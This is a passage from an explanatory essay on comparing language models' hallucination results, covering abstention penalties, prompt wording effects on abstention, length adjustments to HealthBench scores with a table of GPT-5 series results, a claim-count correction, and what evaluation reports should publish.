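The I-CALM result matters because penalizing errors and rewarding abstention can be mathematically equivalent. Losing 3 points for an error sets the same 75% confidence threshold for answering as earning 0.75 points for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version and found in a small test that the penalty version worked about as well. If models generally respond differently to the two, their ranking could depend on which version the evaluator chose.

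Even small changes in a prompt's wording can affect how often a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told several older models to abstain from multiple-choice questions when their confidence fell below a stated threshold. The prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time, and the one they kept made it abstain every time.

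An evaluator who used only the original prompt might have concluded that Gemma couldn't control its abstentions. Choosing the best prompt for each model avoids that mistake, but it means comparing models on different prompts.

Training has not yet made models respond reliably to announced penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites one study in which reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt left models insensitive to it, and another in which a single model trained on many penalties responded only weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better. Announcing a penalty is therefore a good way to test whether a model can adjust its caution on request, but not yet a dependable way to bring two models to the same attempt rate.

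### Correcting for length

For long answers, the equivalent of the attempt rate is the amount a model writes. OpenAI already corrects for length on HealthBench, which tends to favour longer answers because it scores them against a list of criteria.

In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI adjusts scores for the average length of the answers. Scores stay the same at an average of 2,000 characters. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers get a corresponding bonus. OpenAI estimated the size of the adjustment by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings.

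| | Unadjusted score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 drops from the highest score to the lowest after the length adjustment, because its answers are 2,222 characters over the limit and lose 13.3 points.

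The same system card reports GPT-5.5's hallucination results without adjustment, even though OpenAI attributes part of the pattern to longer lists of claims. But the HealthBench formula wouldn't suit those results. Extra length raises a HealthBench score, whereas extra claims usually make the response-level error rate worse, so a correction would have to help long answers instead of penalizing them. A linear correction also wouldn't fit, because the response-level rate flattens out as it approaches 100%.

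A better correction would use the number of claims. If errors are independent and a share *r* of responses with *n* claims contain an error, the share for responses with *m* claims would be 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*m*/*n*). In OpenAI's 2025 tests, 22.0% of o3's responses had a major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's, but o3 made about 8.8 claims per response and GPT-4o about 7.8. Adjusted to 7.8 claims, o3's rate would be 19.8%, slightly lower than GPT-4o's. This adjustment is probably too large, because errors tend to cluster in the same responses, so extra claims add fewer flawed responses than they would if errors were independent.

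The claim-level rate is harder to correct because extra length can raise it, or lower it if the model pads its answer with easy claims. A correction estimated on one test also may not work on another. OpenAI's length adjustment ranges from 0.20 to 3.92 points per 500 characters across the four versions of HealthBench, and models from other companies might need different values.

An evaluator can avoid a fitted correction by asking each model for answers of several lengths, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-4o's biographies. The evaluator could then plot the claim-level hallucination rate against the number of correct claims and compare models where they give the same amount of correct information. Readers would also need the results at each model's normal length, since those are the answers users see.

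### What a report should publish

Most of these comparisons are impossible when a developer publishes only a hallucination rate. A few additions would let readers make them, and the developer already has the data:

- **The count of each grade.** Correct, wrong, partially correct and unattempted answers are enough to calculate every short-answer rate, the F-score, the score at any penalty and the break-even penalty against another model.
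- **The exact prompt, and the grader's instructions.** Both affect the attempt rate, so a score without them is hard to interpret.
- **The number of claims per response, and how many were false.** For long answers, these separate more accurate claims from fewer claims. The report should also state whether the rate pools the claims or averages the responses.
- **The denominator of every rate.** One sentence in the o3 system card would have settled how to read its 33%.

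Beyond this minimum, risk–coverage curves require a grade and a confidence score for each question. Developers could publish both without revealing the questions, so readers could compare models at equal attempt rates even on a private test such as PersonQA.
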